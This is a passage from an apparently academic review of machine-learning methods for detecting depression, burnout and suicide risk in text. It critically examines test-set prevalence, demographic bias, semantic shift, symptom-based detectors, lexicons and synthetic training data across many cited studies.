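Merhbene and colleagues also trained 20 models on randomly chosen control posts. The models' average F1 was 0.35 on the full test set, whereas a model of the same kind had scored 0.88 on a balanced test set of 234 posts. The researchers attribute the drop partly to discarding control posts to balance the training data. But the 20 models' recall and specificity on the full test set were both about 0.91, the same as their accuracy in balanced cross-validation, so the difference in prevalence alone can explain the low F1.

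The single-forum models were right 96% of the time when the controls came from the forum they had trained on, but on the full test set they wrongly flagged about 40% of the control posts on average. The ensemble did much better because it flagged a post only when nearly all of these models did.

When 80% of the 20 random-control models had to vote for burnout before a post was flagged, instead of 50%, false alarms fell from about 265 to 127, but missed burnout posts rose from 7 to 17. Merhbene and colleagues prefer high recall because they expect professionals to look more closely at the people the program flags.

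This test is more realistic than a balanced one, and much larger than the group's later survey of 17 people. But the 2.6% only reflects how many posts of each kind the researchers collected, not how common burnout is. The dataset's 13,568 posts consist of 352 burnout posts and 13,216 controls. They don't include the 979 posts from a depression forum, although the abstract gives the impression that they do. The depression posts appear only in a separate experiment, so the ensemble's test left out the posts most likely to be mistaken for burnout. Some of the "false alarms" seemed to the researchers to describe real burnout, so the true precision on this test set may be a little above 0.28.

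### Who posts in public

The missing depression posts matter because specificity depends on who the non-cases are. Recall likewise depends on who the cases are, and people who post publicly differ from patients and employees in several ways.

Social media users tend to be younger and richer than the general population, according to research cited in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues, 2022). A tenth of Twitter users write 80% of the tweets. The 1,006 Twitter users in Kelley and colleagues' own study were 30 years old on average, and two thirds were women. A staff survey, by contrast, includes people close to retirement and leaves out anyone too ill to work.

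Online and clinical populations also differ in severity and treatment. Datasets based on self-reported diagnoses leave out people who haven't been diagnosed yet, while those based on keyword searches include people who may not be ill. In a study by Kelley and colleagues, only half of the participants who had used depression-related keywords in their tweets reached the clinical cut-off on a questionnaire. A model that used these keywords as its label had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for one that used the questionnaire.

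Access to care also affects who can report a diagnosis. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, cite evidence that Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than White Americans to receive treatment for depression. They examined two Twitter datasets, of 950 and 2,800 users, in which half the users had reported a diagnosis. They inferred gender and ethnicity from the tweets, keeping only predictions with more than 95% confidence. Both datasets had more women and White people, and fewer Hispanic people, than national surveys would suggest. The training portion of the smaller dataset had no Hispanic men.

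### Gender and race

Aguirre and colleagues then trained depression classifiers on each dataset. In the smaller one, F1 was 0.77 for White women, 0.76 for men of colour and 0.41 for women of colour. In the larger one, F1 was highest for women of colour, at 0.91, and lowest for men of colour, at 0.45.

The researchers conclude that the classifiers do worse on people of colour. The gaps are large, but each of the two groups did badly in one dataset and well in the other, so the result may depend on a few people. F1 also depends on how many people in each group are depressed, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the groups' error rates, which don't depend on prevalence, also differed. Training on equal numbers from each group narrowed the gap mainly by making the classifier worse for other groups. In the larger dataset, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.48 for men of colour and fell from 0.84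 to 0.69 for White women.

Classifiers don't always perform better on the same gender. Sherman, Harrigian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Gender*, counted Reddit users as depressed if they had posted in the depression forum. Only 5% of the men and 6% of the women had, too few for a meaningful test, so they rebalanced the data. A model trained on men then scored 0.77 on men and 0.70 on women, and one trained on women had almost the same scores. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, found the opposite in the DAIC interviews, where a version of RoBERTa adapted to mental-health text detected 53% of depressed women but only 39% of depressed men.

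The clearest evidence on race comes from Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*. They matched 434 Black and 434 White American Facebook users on age and gender. All had completed the PHQ-9 and shared their posts. They trained separate models on Black and White users and tested each model on held-out users from both groups. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual depression scores.

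| Type of model | Trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and topics | White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Words and topics | Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| BERT | White users | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| BERT | Black users | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Training on Black users did not help, which suggests that their absence from the training data was not the only problem. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference between 0.39 and 0.13 in groups of this size.

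For example, White users with more severe depression used the word "I" more, but Black users used it more overall, and their use didn't vary with depression. A classifier that treats "I" as a sign of depression would therefore tend to give Black users higher scores whether or not they were depressed. *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities* (Mayor and Bietti, 2023) found a similar pattern across 1,069 US counties. Word patterns associated with depression were more common in counties with more poverty and larger ethnic minority populations, although we can't draw conclusions about individuals from county averages.

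Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they didn't measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024) argues in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* that the setting is a more likely explanation. Facebook posts are highly public, and people who face racism as well as stigma may keep their feelings for more private settings. If so, the result might not apply to what patients tell a doctor.

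Junias and colleagues' interviews offer some support for this. With one labelled example in its instructions, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 for African American participants and 0.66 for White participants. But only nine of the African American participants were depressed. Some differences also remain in private speech. In *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms*, the relation between some markers and symptoms varied with race but not with gender.

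### When words change their meaning

A classifier trained on posts from 2015 relies on how people used words in 2015. *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (Harrigian and Dredze, 2022) studies how this affects estimates of changes in depression during the COVID-19 pandemic. People who wrote that they felt "isolated" in 2019 were probably lonely, but those who wrote it in 2020 may have been in quarantine with their family. The words "panic" and "vulnerable" also began to appear in different contexts.

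The researchers looked for such words by checking whether each word's closest neighbours, the words used in the most similar contexts, had changed over time. A small number of unstable words considerably altered the estimated trend in depression. The size of the estimated change, and sometimes its direction, depended on which words the classifier could use. Without questionnaires from the same users, we can't tell which estimate was right. But checking for unstable words is still worthwhile, because leaving them out can also improve predictions on later posts.

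*A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) examines slower changes in the meanings of "mental health" and "mental illness". In two large text collections, it finds signs that both concepts have broadened and become more closely associated with problems and disease. If healthy people now use clinical words for ordinary stress, an older classifier will flag more healthy people. Updating it with new posts from the same accounts doesn't fully solve this, because self-reported diagnoses also go out of date, as Harrigian and Dredze showed.

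### Depression or general distress?

Most studies compare people who have one condition with healthy controls, so they can't show whether a classifier detects that condition or distress in general. Kelley and colleagues tested this by asking 1,006 Twitter users to complete nine mental-health questionnaires. They trained a model to predict depression scores from word categories in a year of Twitter activity, then tested it on the held-out 30% of participants.

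The predictions correlated with depression at only 0.16, explaining 2.5% of the variation. Age and gender alone did slightly better. The predictions correlated just as strongly with social anxiety (0.16) and, if anything, more strongly with schizotypy, a tendency towards unusual beliefs and experiences (0.19), and generalised anxiety (0.21).

Some overlap is inevitable because many people have both conditions. If depression and anxiety scores correlate at 0.7, a model that detects only depression, with a correlation of 0.16, should correlate with anxiety at about 0.11. The test included about 300 people, which gives each correlation a margin of error of about ±0.11, so the order of the conditions is uncertain. Still, nothing in the results suggests a signal specific to depression. When the researchers statistically removed what three broad groups of symptoms had in common, "I" and "me" were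 most closely linked to compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts, not to anxiety and depression.

The low correlations may be partly due to using Twitter and fixed word categories, since Rai and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.39 for White Facebook users with a richer set of features. Specificity remains an open question in newer work too. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, a study of young adults' accounts of their own memories, leaves to future research whether its markers reflect depression or a general tendency towards negative emotion.

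In a separate experiment, Merhbene and colleagues' classifier distinguished burnout posts from depression posts with 84% accuracy. It could have relied on the posts' topics, because the burnout posts came from a search for the word "burnout" and the depression posts came from a depression forum.

A classifier that detects general distress will have lower precision in a clinic than the precision formula predicts. Suppose it flags 80% of people with depression, 60% of people who have only anxiety, and 10% of everyone else. In a population where 5% have depression and 5% have only anxiety, its specificity for depression is 0.87. With that specificity, the formula gives a precision of 0.73 for a clinic where 30% of patients have depression. If another 50% of the clinic's patients have only anxiety, the actual precision will be 0.43.

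## Symptom questionnaires and curated word lists

A depression classifier can rely on anything that separates the two groups in its training data, such as recipes or a liking for Harry Styles. One remedy is to restrict it to the symptoms that clinicians ask about. Poor sleep can be a symptom of depression whether someone mentions it in a forum or in a staff survey, so a classifier that relies on symptoms should depend less on how people write on one website. Researchers have tried this with questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 and with lexicons, which are curated lists of words or phrases tied to a symptom or condition.

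### Nine symptom detectors

In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022) trained one detector for each PHQ-9 item: loss of interest, low mood, sleep, fatigue, eating, self-esteem, concentration, unusually slow or restless movement, and self-harm.

They had no posts with symptom labels, so they wrote 968 phrase patterns, such as "can't fall back to sleep", with 70 to 145 for each symptom. They searched for these in posts from 127 mental-health forums on Reddit and in the SMHD dataset, and used the matching posts as positive examples. Before training, they removed four common kinds of false match: cheerful posts ("stayed up all night playing a game"), hypothetical ones, negated ones, and posts about somebody else's symptoms.

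The negative examples were deliberately hard. Some mentioned sleep but no sleep problem, some described a different symptom, and some were positive examples in which the researchers had changed "I" to "she". A detector that only matched the word "sleep" would get these wrong.

The trained detectors give every post nine scores, so a person's posting history becomes a table with one row per post and nine columns. A second small network combines the scores of neighbouring posts and predicts whether the person is depressed. The detectors stay fixed while this network trains, because otherwise the sleep detector could start detecting other differences between depressed users and controls.

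Nguyen and colleagues compared six versions, here in order from the most to the least constrained:

- Count the matching phrases and flag anyone above a threshold.
- Give the phrase matches to the second network.
- Give it the nine symptom scores.
- Give it the detectors' internal numbers, which hold more detail than the scores.
- Give it the nine scores and a tenth that has no fixed meaning and can adapt to the training data.
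- Give it BERT's representation of each post, with no symptoms at all.

### Moving between three Reddit datasets

The researchers trained and tested each version on three datasets. The "forum" set has 6,805 people from Reddit's depression forum and 57,155 controls from a general question-and-answer forum. The "large self-report" set is the collection of about 9,000 people with self-reported diagnoses, which excludes posts in mental-health forums. The "small self-report" set has 214 depressed users and 1,493 controls, and includes such posts.

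| Trained on | Tested on | AUC, symptom scores | AUC, BERT | F1, counting phrases | F1, symptom scores | F1, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Forum | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Large self-report | Large self-report | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Small self-report | Small self-report | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Forum | Large self-report | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
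| Forum | Small self-report | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Large self-report | Forum | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Large self-report | Small self-report | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Small self-report | Forum | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Small self-report | Large self-report | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The constraint lowers performance within a dataset, where the symptom scores reach an average F1 of 0.55, against 0.69 for BERT. When the models are trained on one dataset and tested on another, the symptom scores outperform BERT, averaging 0.43 against 0.36 over the six pairings. Counting phrases also beats BERT there, with an average of 0.39. The version that uses the detectors' internal numbers loses less within a dataset (0.60) and does about as well as the symptom scores between datasets (0.43).

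BERT's worst result was an F1 of 0.15 on the small self-report set, below the roughly 0.22 that flagging everybody would get. But its AUC there was 0.84, so it ranked people about as well as the symptom scores did (0.85) and evidently flagged too few of them. Nguyen and colleagues had fixed the threshold at 0.5, because nobody can safely tune a threshold for a dataset they haven't seen. In this case, using symptoms helped mainly by keeping the scores on a scale that suited this threshold.

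The symptom scores ranked people much better than BERT in only two of the six moves, from the forum set to the large self-report set and from the small self-report set to the forum set. In both cases, the training data included posts in mental-health forums. When the training data came from the large self-report set, which excludes such posts, the symptom scores had no advantage over BERT, although the detectors' internal numbers did better than BERT on the forum set, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.82. Constraining the model to symptoms seems to help most when the training data offer an easy shortcut.

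The comparison with BERT isn't quite fair, because the symptom detectors were also trained on posts from 127 mental-health forums, and the BERT version wasn't. The extra posts probably don't explain all of the better transfer, though. The version with a tenth, adaptable score used the same detectors, but that one score was enough to let it rely on the shortcut again. Its AUC fell to 0.59 when it was trained on the forum set and tested on the large self-report set, compared with 0.78 for the nine scores alone.

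### Do the detectors detect symptoms?

Annotators labelled about 100 posts per symptom by hand to check the detectors. F1 ranged from 0.54 for loss of interest to 0.87 for eating. Nguyen and colleagues judge this good for detectors that learned from automatic labels, but 75 of the 100 test posts for loss of interest did show the symptom, so flagging every post would have scored 0.86. The detectors for low mood and sleep also fall short of that baseline. (This assumes that F1 refers to posts with the symptom, as it refers to the depressed group elsewhere in the paper.)

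Removing the loss-of-interest detector nevertheless lowered the F1 for depression by 0.13, one of the largest drops for any symptom. Because the detector recognises loss of interest poorly but still helps to predict depression, it may be responding to something else, such as general unhappiness.

Some of the detectors' errors came from phrases that only look like symptoms, such as "I completely lost my interest in him", which describes the end of a romance. The researchers respond that one such remark means little but that repeated ones might be significant. That reasoning works for their models, which used up to 400 posts per person, but not for an employee who answers one survey question and has no chance to repeat a remark.

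### Swapping one questionnaire for another

Phrase patterns take a long time to write, and those by Nguyen and colleagues cover only depression. In *A Simple and Flexible Modeling for Mental Disorder Detection*, Song, Shin and colleagues (2023) instead compare each post directly with symptom descriptions from the diagnostic manual DSM-5 and online self-tests.

A language model first turns the post and every symptom description into numbers. The same small network then extracts features of short word sequences from both, and the program scores their similarity from −1 to 1. It averages the scores for all descriptions of a symptom to get one number per symptom. A final layer learns how much weight to give each symptom. This scheme has nine symptoms for depression, seven for generalised anxiety disorder, nine for borderline personality disorder, and 17 for bipolar disorder, including the nine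 for depression.

Song and colleagues trained the model to distinguish posts in a forum for one condition from random Reddit posts. It reached an F1 of 0.896 for depression, compared with 0.886 for the language model RoBERTa on its own. When they gave it descriptions of the wrong condition, such as borderline personality disorder for the depression task, F1 fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 across all combinations. The right descriptions always gave the best results, but they made little difference when the model had thousands of labelled posts to learn from.

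The descriptions mattered more when the labelled posts came from a different condition than the one being tested. A model trained on depression posts and tested on bipolar posts had an F1 of 0.67 with descriptions of depression and 0.77 with descriptions of bipolar disorder. Switching to descriptions of the tested condition raised F1 from 0.60 to 0.68 for borderline personality disorder and from 0.56 to 0.60 for anxiety. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, matched the anxiety score without any descriptions. Going from nine symptoms to 17 means retraining the model, because the final layer needs one weight per symptom, but it avoids collecting bipolar posts, which takes the most work.

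All these tests use random Reddit posts as controls, so a model can do well by detecting that a post is about mental illness. Song and colleagues also tested their depression model on the large self-report set, where that clue is missing. Its AUC was 0.52, and BERT's was 0.51. Their model did outperform every baseline, as they report, but all the models were close to chance. On the small self-report set, which keeps posts from mental-health forums, their model's AUC was 0.80.

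When Song and colleagues ran Nguyen and colleagues' method, it also scored about 0.52 on the large self-report set, while Nguyen and colleagues had reported 0.78 after training on posts from the same depression forum. The most likely reason for the difference is that Song and colleagues trained on single posts, whereas Nguyen and colleagues combined hundreds of posts per person. If so, the lower score is more relevant to a survey with a single open question.

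### How to build and score a lexicon

A lexicon is simpler than either of these models, and people can read all of it. Developers usually start with a definition of the symptom and a few seed terms. They then add synonyms and everyday phrases, ask experts to rate how well each phrase fits the symptom, and remove those that fit poorly.

*Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* describes a lexicon whose phrases came from psychological theory, validated questionnaires and 200 real chats. Two experts on suicide then independently sorted sentences from 50 other chats into the lexicon's categories. Their agreement was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also rated the phrases' relevance at an average of 4.14 out of 5.

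A language model can do the expansion in seconds. In *Using large language models to create lexicons for interpretable text models*, GPT-4 Turbo drafted phrases for 49 known risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, including hopelessness, loneliness and direct self-injury. Clinicians who specialise in suicide research then checked the phrases, and the researchers released the result as the Suicide Risk Lexicon. A demonstration on the PyPI page for the accompanying software, *construct-tracker*, shows why this check matters. GPT-4o returned 33 words when asked for words about insight, including "vision", "depth" and "apprehension". In a patient's message, "vision" is more likely to refer to eyesight and "apprehension" to fear.

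To score a text, the program counts the matches for each risk factor and usually divides by the number of words. A simple statistical model can then learn from labelled examples how much weight to give each count. Dividing by length makes long texts comparable, but it can inflate scores when a lexicon used on forum posts is applied to short survey answers. Four matches in a 400-word post give 0.01, while one match in an eight-word answer gives 0.125. A model with weights suited to the posts would rate that answer as extremely high-risk.

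### A phrase list at work

Suppose a small lexicon contains "hopeless", "want to die" and "exhausted all the time", and ignores a phrase if one of the three words before it is a negation, such as "not" or "don't". The following sentences are invented.

| Text | What the program does | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not hopeless about this job." | Ignores "hopeless" because of "not" | Yes |
| "Not a day goes by when I don't feel hopeless." | Ignores "hopeless" because of "don't" | No, the writer feels hopeless every day |
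| "I'm dying to see the new office." | Finds no match | Yes |
| "My microphone was on the whole time. I want to die." | Counts "want to die" | No, the writer is embarrassed |
| "I was exhausted after the night shift." | Finds no match | Yes |
| "We moved house last week and I was exhausted all the time, but I'm fine now." | Counts "exhausted all the time" | No, it has passed |

Further rules can fix each error, but they introduce new ones. A rule that ignores "want to die" near words about embarrassment would miss someone who wants to die because of shame. The list also matches nothing in "Tired mostly. Takes a while to get going", although an exhausted person could well write that.

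Figures of speech also cause problems in real messages. *In their own words*, a set of case studies of what adolescents typed on their phones before going to hospital, used a lexicon adapted to young people's slang and emoji. It notes that this lexicon can't tell active intent from jokes or hyperbole.

### The Suicide Risk Lexicon and language models

Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, tested the Suicide Risk Lexicon on conversations from Crisis Text Line, a free American service where people in distress exchange messages with trained volunteers. After each conversation, the volunteer recorded which issues came up. For each of 13 issues, such as suicidal thoughts, eating disorders or bullying, the programs had to identify the conversations about it in a balanced test set of 600. The researchers ran a similar test on 11 Reddit forums.

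The table gives average AUCs. The last column shows the share of the experts' most typical phrases for each issue, such as "anorexia" for eating disorders, that a program recognised without surrounding text. Where a program was run on both tests, the figure is for the crisis conversations.

| Method | Labelled examples per issue | AUC, crisis conversations | AUC, Reddit | Typical phrases recognised |
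|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC word categories | 4,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 77% |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 300 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 97% |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 4,000 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 99% |
| Similarity to lexicon phrases | 0 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 0 | 0.82 | – | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | – | 0.91 | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | – | 0.91 | 94% |

With 4,000 labelled examples per issue, the lexicon beat every language model in the comparison. With 300, which is more than many clinics could label, it did slightly worse than Gemma 7B, a small Google model that needed no labelled examples. Because the crisis conversations are confidential, the researchers analysed them only with models run on their own computers, not with GPT-4o or Gemini. The language models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

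The similarity method is a compromise between a lexicon and the approach of Song and colleagues. It splits a text into clauses, converts the clauses and the lexicon's phrases into numbers, and takes the closest match. It can therefore match "attempted suicide" to "suicide attempt", which an ordinary phrase list would miss, but negation still causes errors.

The lexicon's near-perfect score for typical phrases was almost guaranteed, since the phrases came from the lexicon. The other programs' scores are more useful. LIWC had a respectable AUC but missed nearly a quarter of the phrases that experts consider obvious. Such gaps can go unnoticed in an ordinary test set if the phrases are rare in it.

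Low and colleagues also tested how well they could predict which conversations would end with a call to the emergency services. This happened in 206 of the 2,358 test conversations (9%). They measured similarity to the lexicon's phrases for all 49 risk factors and gave the results to a model made of decision trees. Averaged over all thresholds, the model's precision was about 0.52 after the first quarter of a typical conversation's messages and 0.62 at the end. Based on the counts, random guessing would give about 0.09, but the researchers compare their results with 0.22.

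The most important predictor was talk of lethal means, which is unsurprising because the emergency cases had a plan, means and a timeframe, while people in the comparison group wanted to die but had none of these. Leaving out everybody in between also made the task easier than a supervisor's real decision.

Low and colleagues themselves write that an existing lexicon is rarely the best option, because it ignores context, and that language models already dominate. They would still use a lexicon when people need to see exactly why a program flagged a text, or when privacy rules out an outside service. They would also use one alongside a language model to make sure that certain phrases are never missed.

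### From a phrase to a diagnosis

The crisis conversations are real messages from people in distress, but this was an internal test because the lexicon's weights came from conversations on the same service. The labels also recorded what people had talked about, not what illness they had. The questionnaire-based models have been tested across datasets, but only ones from Reddit. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their models are likely to fail on other sources, such as clinical notes, and Song and colleagues say that their results may not reflect performance in a clinic. The Swiss burnout study tested a classifier trained on symptom phrases against questionnaire results, but with only 17 people.

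Word lists for clinicians' notes need a different vocabulary. *Using General-purpose Sentiment Lexicons for Suicide Risk Assessment in Electronic Health Records* found that general lists of positive and negative words had no sentiment value for "overdose" or "dsh", short for deliberate self-harm. The word "low" was ambiguous because low mood is a bad sign and low risk is a good one.

Patients' vocabulary varies as well. *Identifying Suicide-Related Language in Smartphone Keyboard Entries Among High-Risk Adolescents* reports that a lexicon designed for young people had higher recall and precision than lexicons that were not. The symptom detectors of Nguyen and colleagues also depend on how people write in mental-health forums. When the researchers left those forums out of the training data, the detectors' average F1 fell by nearly 0.23. So the method makes a classifier less dependent on one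 dataset, but the classifier still learns to recognize symptoms mostly from the writing of people who discuss their illness online.

Correctly recognising a symptom doesn't establish a disorder, because a detector registers only that someone mentioned a problem, not how often it occurred. Nguyen and colleagues tried to follow the PHQ-9 more closely by adding up symptoms within two-week windows, but this worked worse because many windows contained too few posts. Fatigue and poor sleep are also symptoms of both depression and generalised anxiety disorder, so relying on symptoms isn't enough to distinguish depression from general distress.

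Nguyen and colleagues reply that they intend their models as aids for professionals, who can read and judge the posts behind each symptom score. This is an advantage over a probability alone. In one example, their model pointed to posts about low self-esteem and having nothing fun left in life, while BERT relied on posts about loneliness and fear of life after college.

People can also have a symptom and not mention it. Low and colleagues suggest asking a more specific question, such as what has worried the person most today, then using another question or a rating scale if the severity is unclear. But questionnaires can miss symptoms too. Low (2024), in *Speech and text psychometrics*, asked people with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour to describe their thoughts over several days, and found that the open answers captured suicidal thinking that rating scales had missed.

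## Synthetic training text

When phrase lists are inadequate and labelled texts from patients are scarce, a language model can write thousands of training examples at little cost. Researchers call these examples synthetic text and the model the generator. But a classifier trained on synthetic text learns how the generator portrays depression, and patients may write quite differently.

### Where the labels come from

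There are four common ways to make synthetic text.

| Method | Source of the label | What the generator adds |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a real example | The label of the original | New wording, sometimes a new style |
| Expand a symptom phrase | The symptom behind the phrase | A sentence and a situation |
| Write from a patient profile | The diagnosis, score or risk level in the instructions | A whole story |
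| Generate a whole record or interview | A real patient's diagnosis, the instructions, or labels that the generator writes itself | A story and a document format |

Suppose the writer of "Tired mostly. Takes a while to get going" scored 12 on the PHQ-9. The paraphrase "Mainly tired, and slow to start" keeps the link to a real questionnaire result but gives a classifier little new information. From the phrase "exhausted all the time", a generator might produce "I'm exhausted all the time, even after a weekend off". That sentence is new, but no real person wrote it and completed a questionnaire. If the generator starts from a profile such as "nurse, 34, PHQ-9 score of 12", it invents nearly all the text, and the label is correct only if such a nurse would write that way.

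Whichever method developers use, the synthetic text contains no facts about a clinic's own patients except those they supply. The rest comes from the generator's training data, much of which is web text, so some of the problems of scraped data can return. The Swiss burnout study used the second method, and its GPT-3.5 sentences did not consistently improve on the hand-made list they came from.

### A fair test

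The basic test is to train a classifier on synthetic text, test it on real text from the target domain, and compare the result with a baseline. Suppose a clinic has 400 labelled answers and keeps 200 of them for testing. It trains one classifier on the other 200, and a second on the same 200 plus 2,000 synthetic answers. If F1 rises from 0.60 to 0.66, the synthetic answers helped. But if labelling another 50 real answers would also have raised F1 to 0.66, the 2,000 synthetic answers helped only as much as 50 real ones. Training on 200 synthetic answers alone would show how they compare with the same number of real ones.

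The test answers must also stay out of the generator's instructions. Otherwise the training set could contain paraphrases of them.

Developers usually check synthetic text for fidelity (whether it resembles real text), utility (whether it trains a good classifier) and privacy, according to *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026). Some of the studies below show that high fidelity doesn't guarantee utility.

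### Results on clinical text

Ive, Viani and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this kind in *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing*. They extracted key phrases from the discharge summaries of about 24,000 psychiatric patients in south London, then trained a neural network to rebuild each sentence from its key phrases and details such as the patient's diagnosis, age and gender. They used this network to make artificial versions of the summaries of 1,349 other patients.

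The researchers trained classifiers to recognise six diagnoses, using either the real or the artificial summaries, and tested them on real summaries. Each artificial summary replaced one real summary, so both training sets had the same number of summaries. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Classifier | Real summaries | Artificial, all key phrases | Artificial, about three phrases per sentence plus patient details | Artificial, one phrase per sentence plus patient details | Key phrases only, no generated text |
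|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Topic-based | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Word and phrase counts | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The best classifier, the convolutional network, had a statistically significant drop from 0.48 to 0.43, although Ive and colleagues call the results comparable. The topic-based classifier did as well with bare key phrases as with real summaries, so the generated sentences did not help it. The method also requires a large archive of real records, so it could help a hospital share its data but not a developer who has none.

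In *Detecting the Clinical Features of Difficult-to-Treat Depression using Synthetic Data*, Lorge, Joyce and colleagues (2024) started without any records. They asked GPT-3.5 to write 3,000 clinical notes and mark 20 factors that can make depression hard to treat, such as childhood abuse or repeated hospital stays. The labels distinguished present factors from absent ones. A version of BERT trained on these notes had an F1 of 0.65 on held-out synthetic notes, but only 0.30 on 482 psychiatrist-labelled sentences from real notes.

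The researchers then looked for the causes and changed the training text. They removed most of the passages that seemed mislabeled and gave more weight to passages that didn't just repeat the label's words. They also deleted articles, pronouns and punctuation at random, because real notes often leave these out. F1 on the real sentences doubled to 0.60, and reached 0.70 when they ignored the difference between present and absent.

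This is good evidence that the quality of synthetic text matters, but 0.60 is probably slightly too high, because the researchers had studied the errors on these same 482 sentences before making the changes. They had also dropped one factor, old age, on which the classifier performed poorly, and merged two others. Because they trained only on synthetic text, we don't know how many labelled real sentences would have worked as well.

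Interview transcripts are scarcer than notes. In *Synthetic Data Generation with LLM for Improved Depression Prediction*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the DAIC interviews, which come with scores from 0 to 24 on the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 without the question on self-harm. They first had Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, generate whole transcripts, but these stayed too close to the originals and contained a lot of stuttering and digression. So they had it summarise each real interview, then write three new summaries with different life stories and randomly chosen scores.

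They tested BERT on Llama's summaries of other real interviews. Its predictions were off by 4.71 points on average after training on real summaries, 4.06 after training on synthetic ones, and 3.66 after training on both. But BERT trained on real summaries was a weak baseline, since an earlier model trained on the real transcripts had an error of 3.80, and GPT-4o had one of 4.50 without any training on the interviews.

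The synthetic set was also three times as large as the real one, and it contained many more severe cases because the random scores covered the whole scale evenly. Repeating the real summaries of severely depressed people might have produced part of the gain. A clear advantage of the design is that Llama wrote both the training and the test summaries. This avoids the mismatch in style that Lorge and colleagues had to repair, as long as a clinic runs every new interview through the same model.

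*Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) uses whole interviews generated from profiles with demographic details and typical symptoms. Fewer than 1% of the generated sessions failed human checks, but these checks covered criteria such as originality and a safe tone, so a session can pass without sounding like a depressed person.

### Tests on social media or on more synthetic text

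Many studies of synthetic text never test on clinical writing. In *Socially Aware Synthetic Data Generation for Suicidal Ideation Detection*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2024) used GPT-3.5, Google's Flan-T5 and Meta's Llama 2 to write short posts on 14 topics that psychologists associate with suicide, such as unemployment and bullying. They requested both suicidal and non-suicidal texts for each topic. They tested ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on real posts by 172 Reddit users, 110 of whom were labelled "suicidal".

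| Training text | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real posts by 561 users | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5 posts | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Posts from all three generators | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 posts and 10% of the real posts | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 posts and 30% of the real posts | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| *No training: flag everyone* | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Ghanadian and colleagues emphasise the score of 0.88, which is slightly above the score from training on all the real posts, even though this classifier used only 30% of them alongside the synthetic posts. However, its accuracy was lower, at 0.83 against 0.87. They didn't train a classifier on that 30% alone, so we can't tell how much the synthetic posts contributed.

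The score for real posts is doubtful. The paper gives the same accuracy and F1 for this two-level task as for a harder one with four levels of risk. On this test set, a classifier with 87% accuracy would have an F1 of at least 0.88 for the suicidal group, so the 0.87 probably comes from the four-level task. A classifier trained on real posts for the two-level task might well score higher.

In a later study, *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2025) looked for risk factors that people rarely discuss in the real posts, such as racism, and used GPT-3.5 to generate text about them. F1 on the Reddit test rose from 0.87 to 0.91. The starting score is again 0.87, so the same doubt may apply. The approach makes sense for a clinic too, but this result only shows that it works on Reddit.

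In *Leveraging reddit data for context-enhanced synthetic health data generation*, Garg, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 to rewrite 2,173 Reddit posts as clinical notes, keeping each post's label for whether it showed low self-esteem. A classifier trained and tested on the original posts had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.86 for one trained and tested on the rewritten notes.

The rewriting probably made the task easier. Along with each post, Llama received any phrases that annotators had marked as signs of low self-esteem, so it could feature them prominently in the notes, including those used for testing. In a real clinic, nobody would have marked these phrases in advance. Doctors also rarely record low self-esteem explicitly, as Garg and colleagues point out, whereas Llama had instructions to preserve it. The researchers leave tests on real notes to future work.

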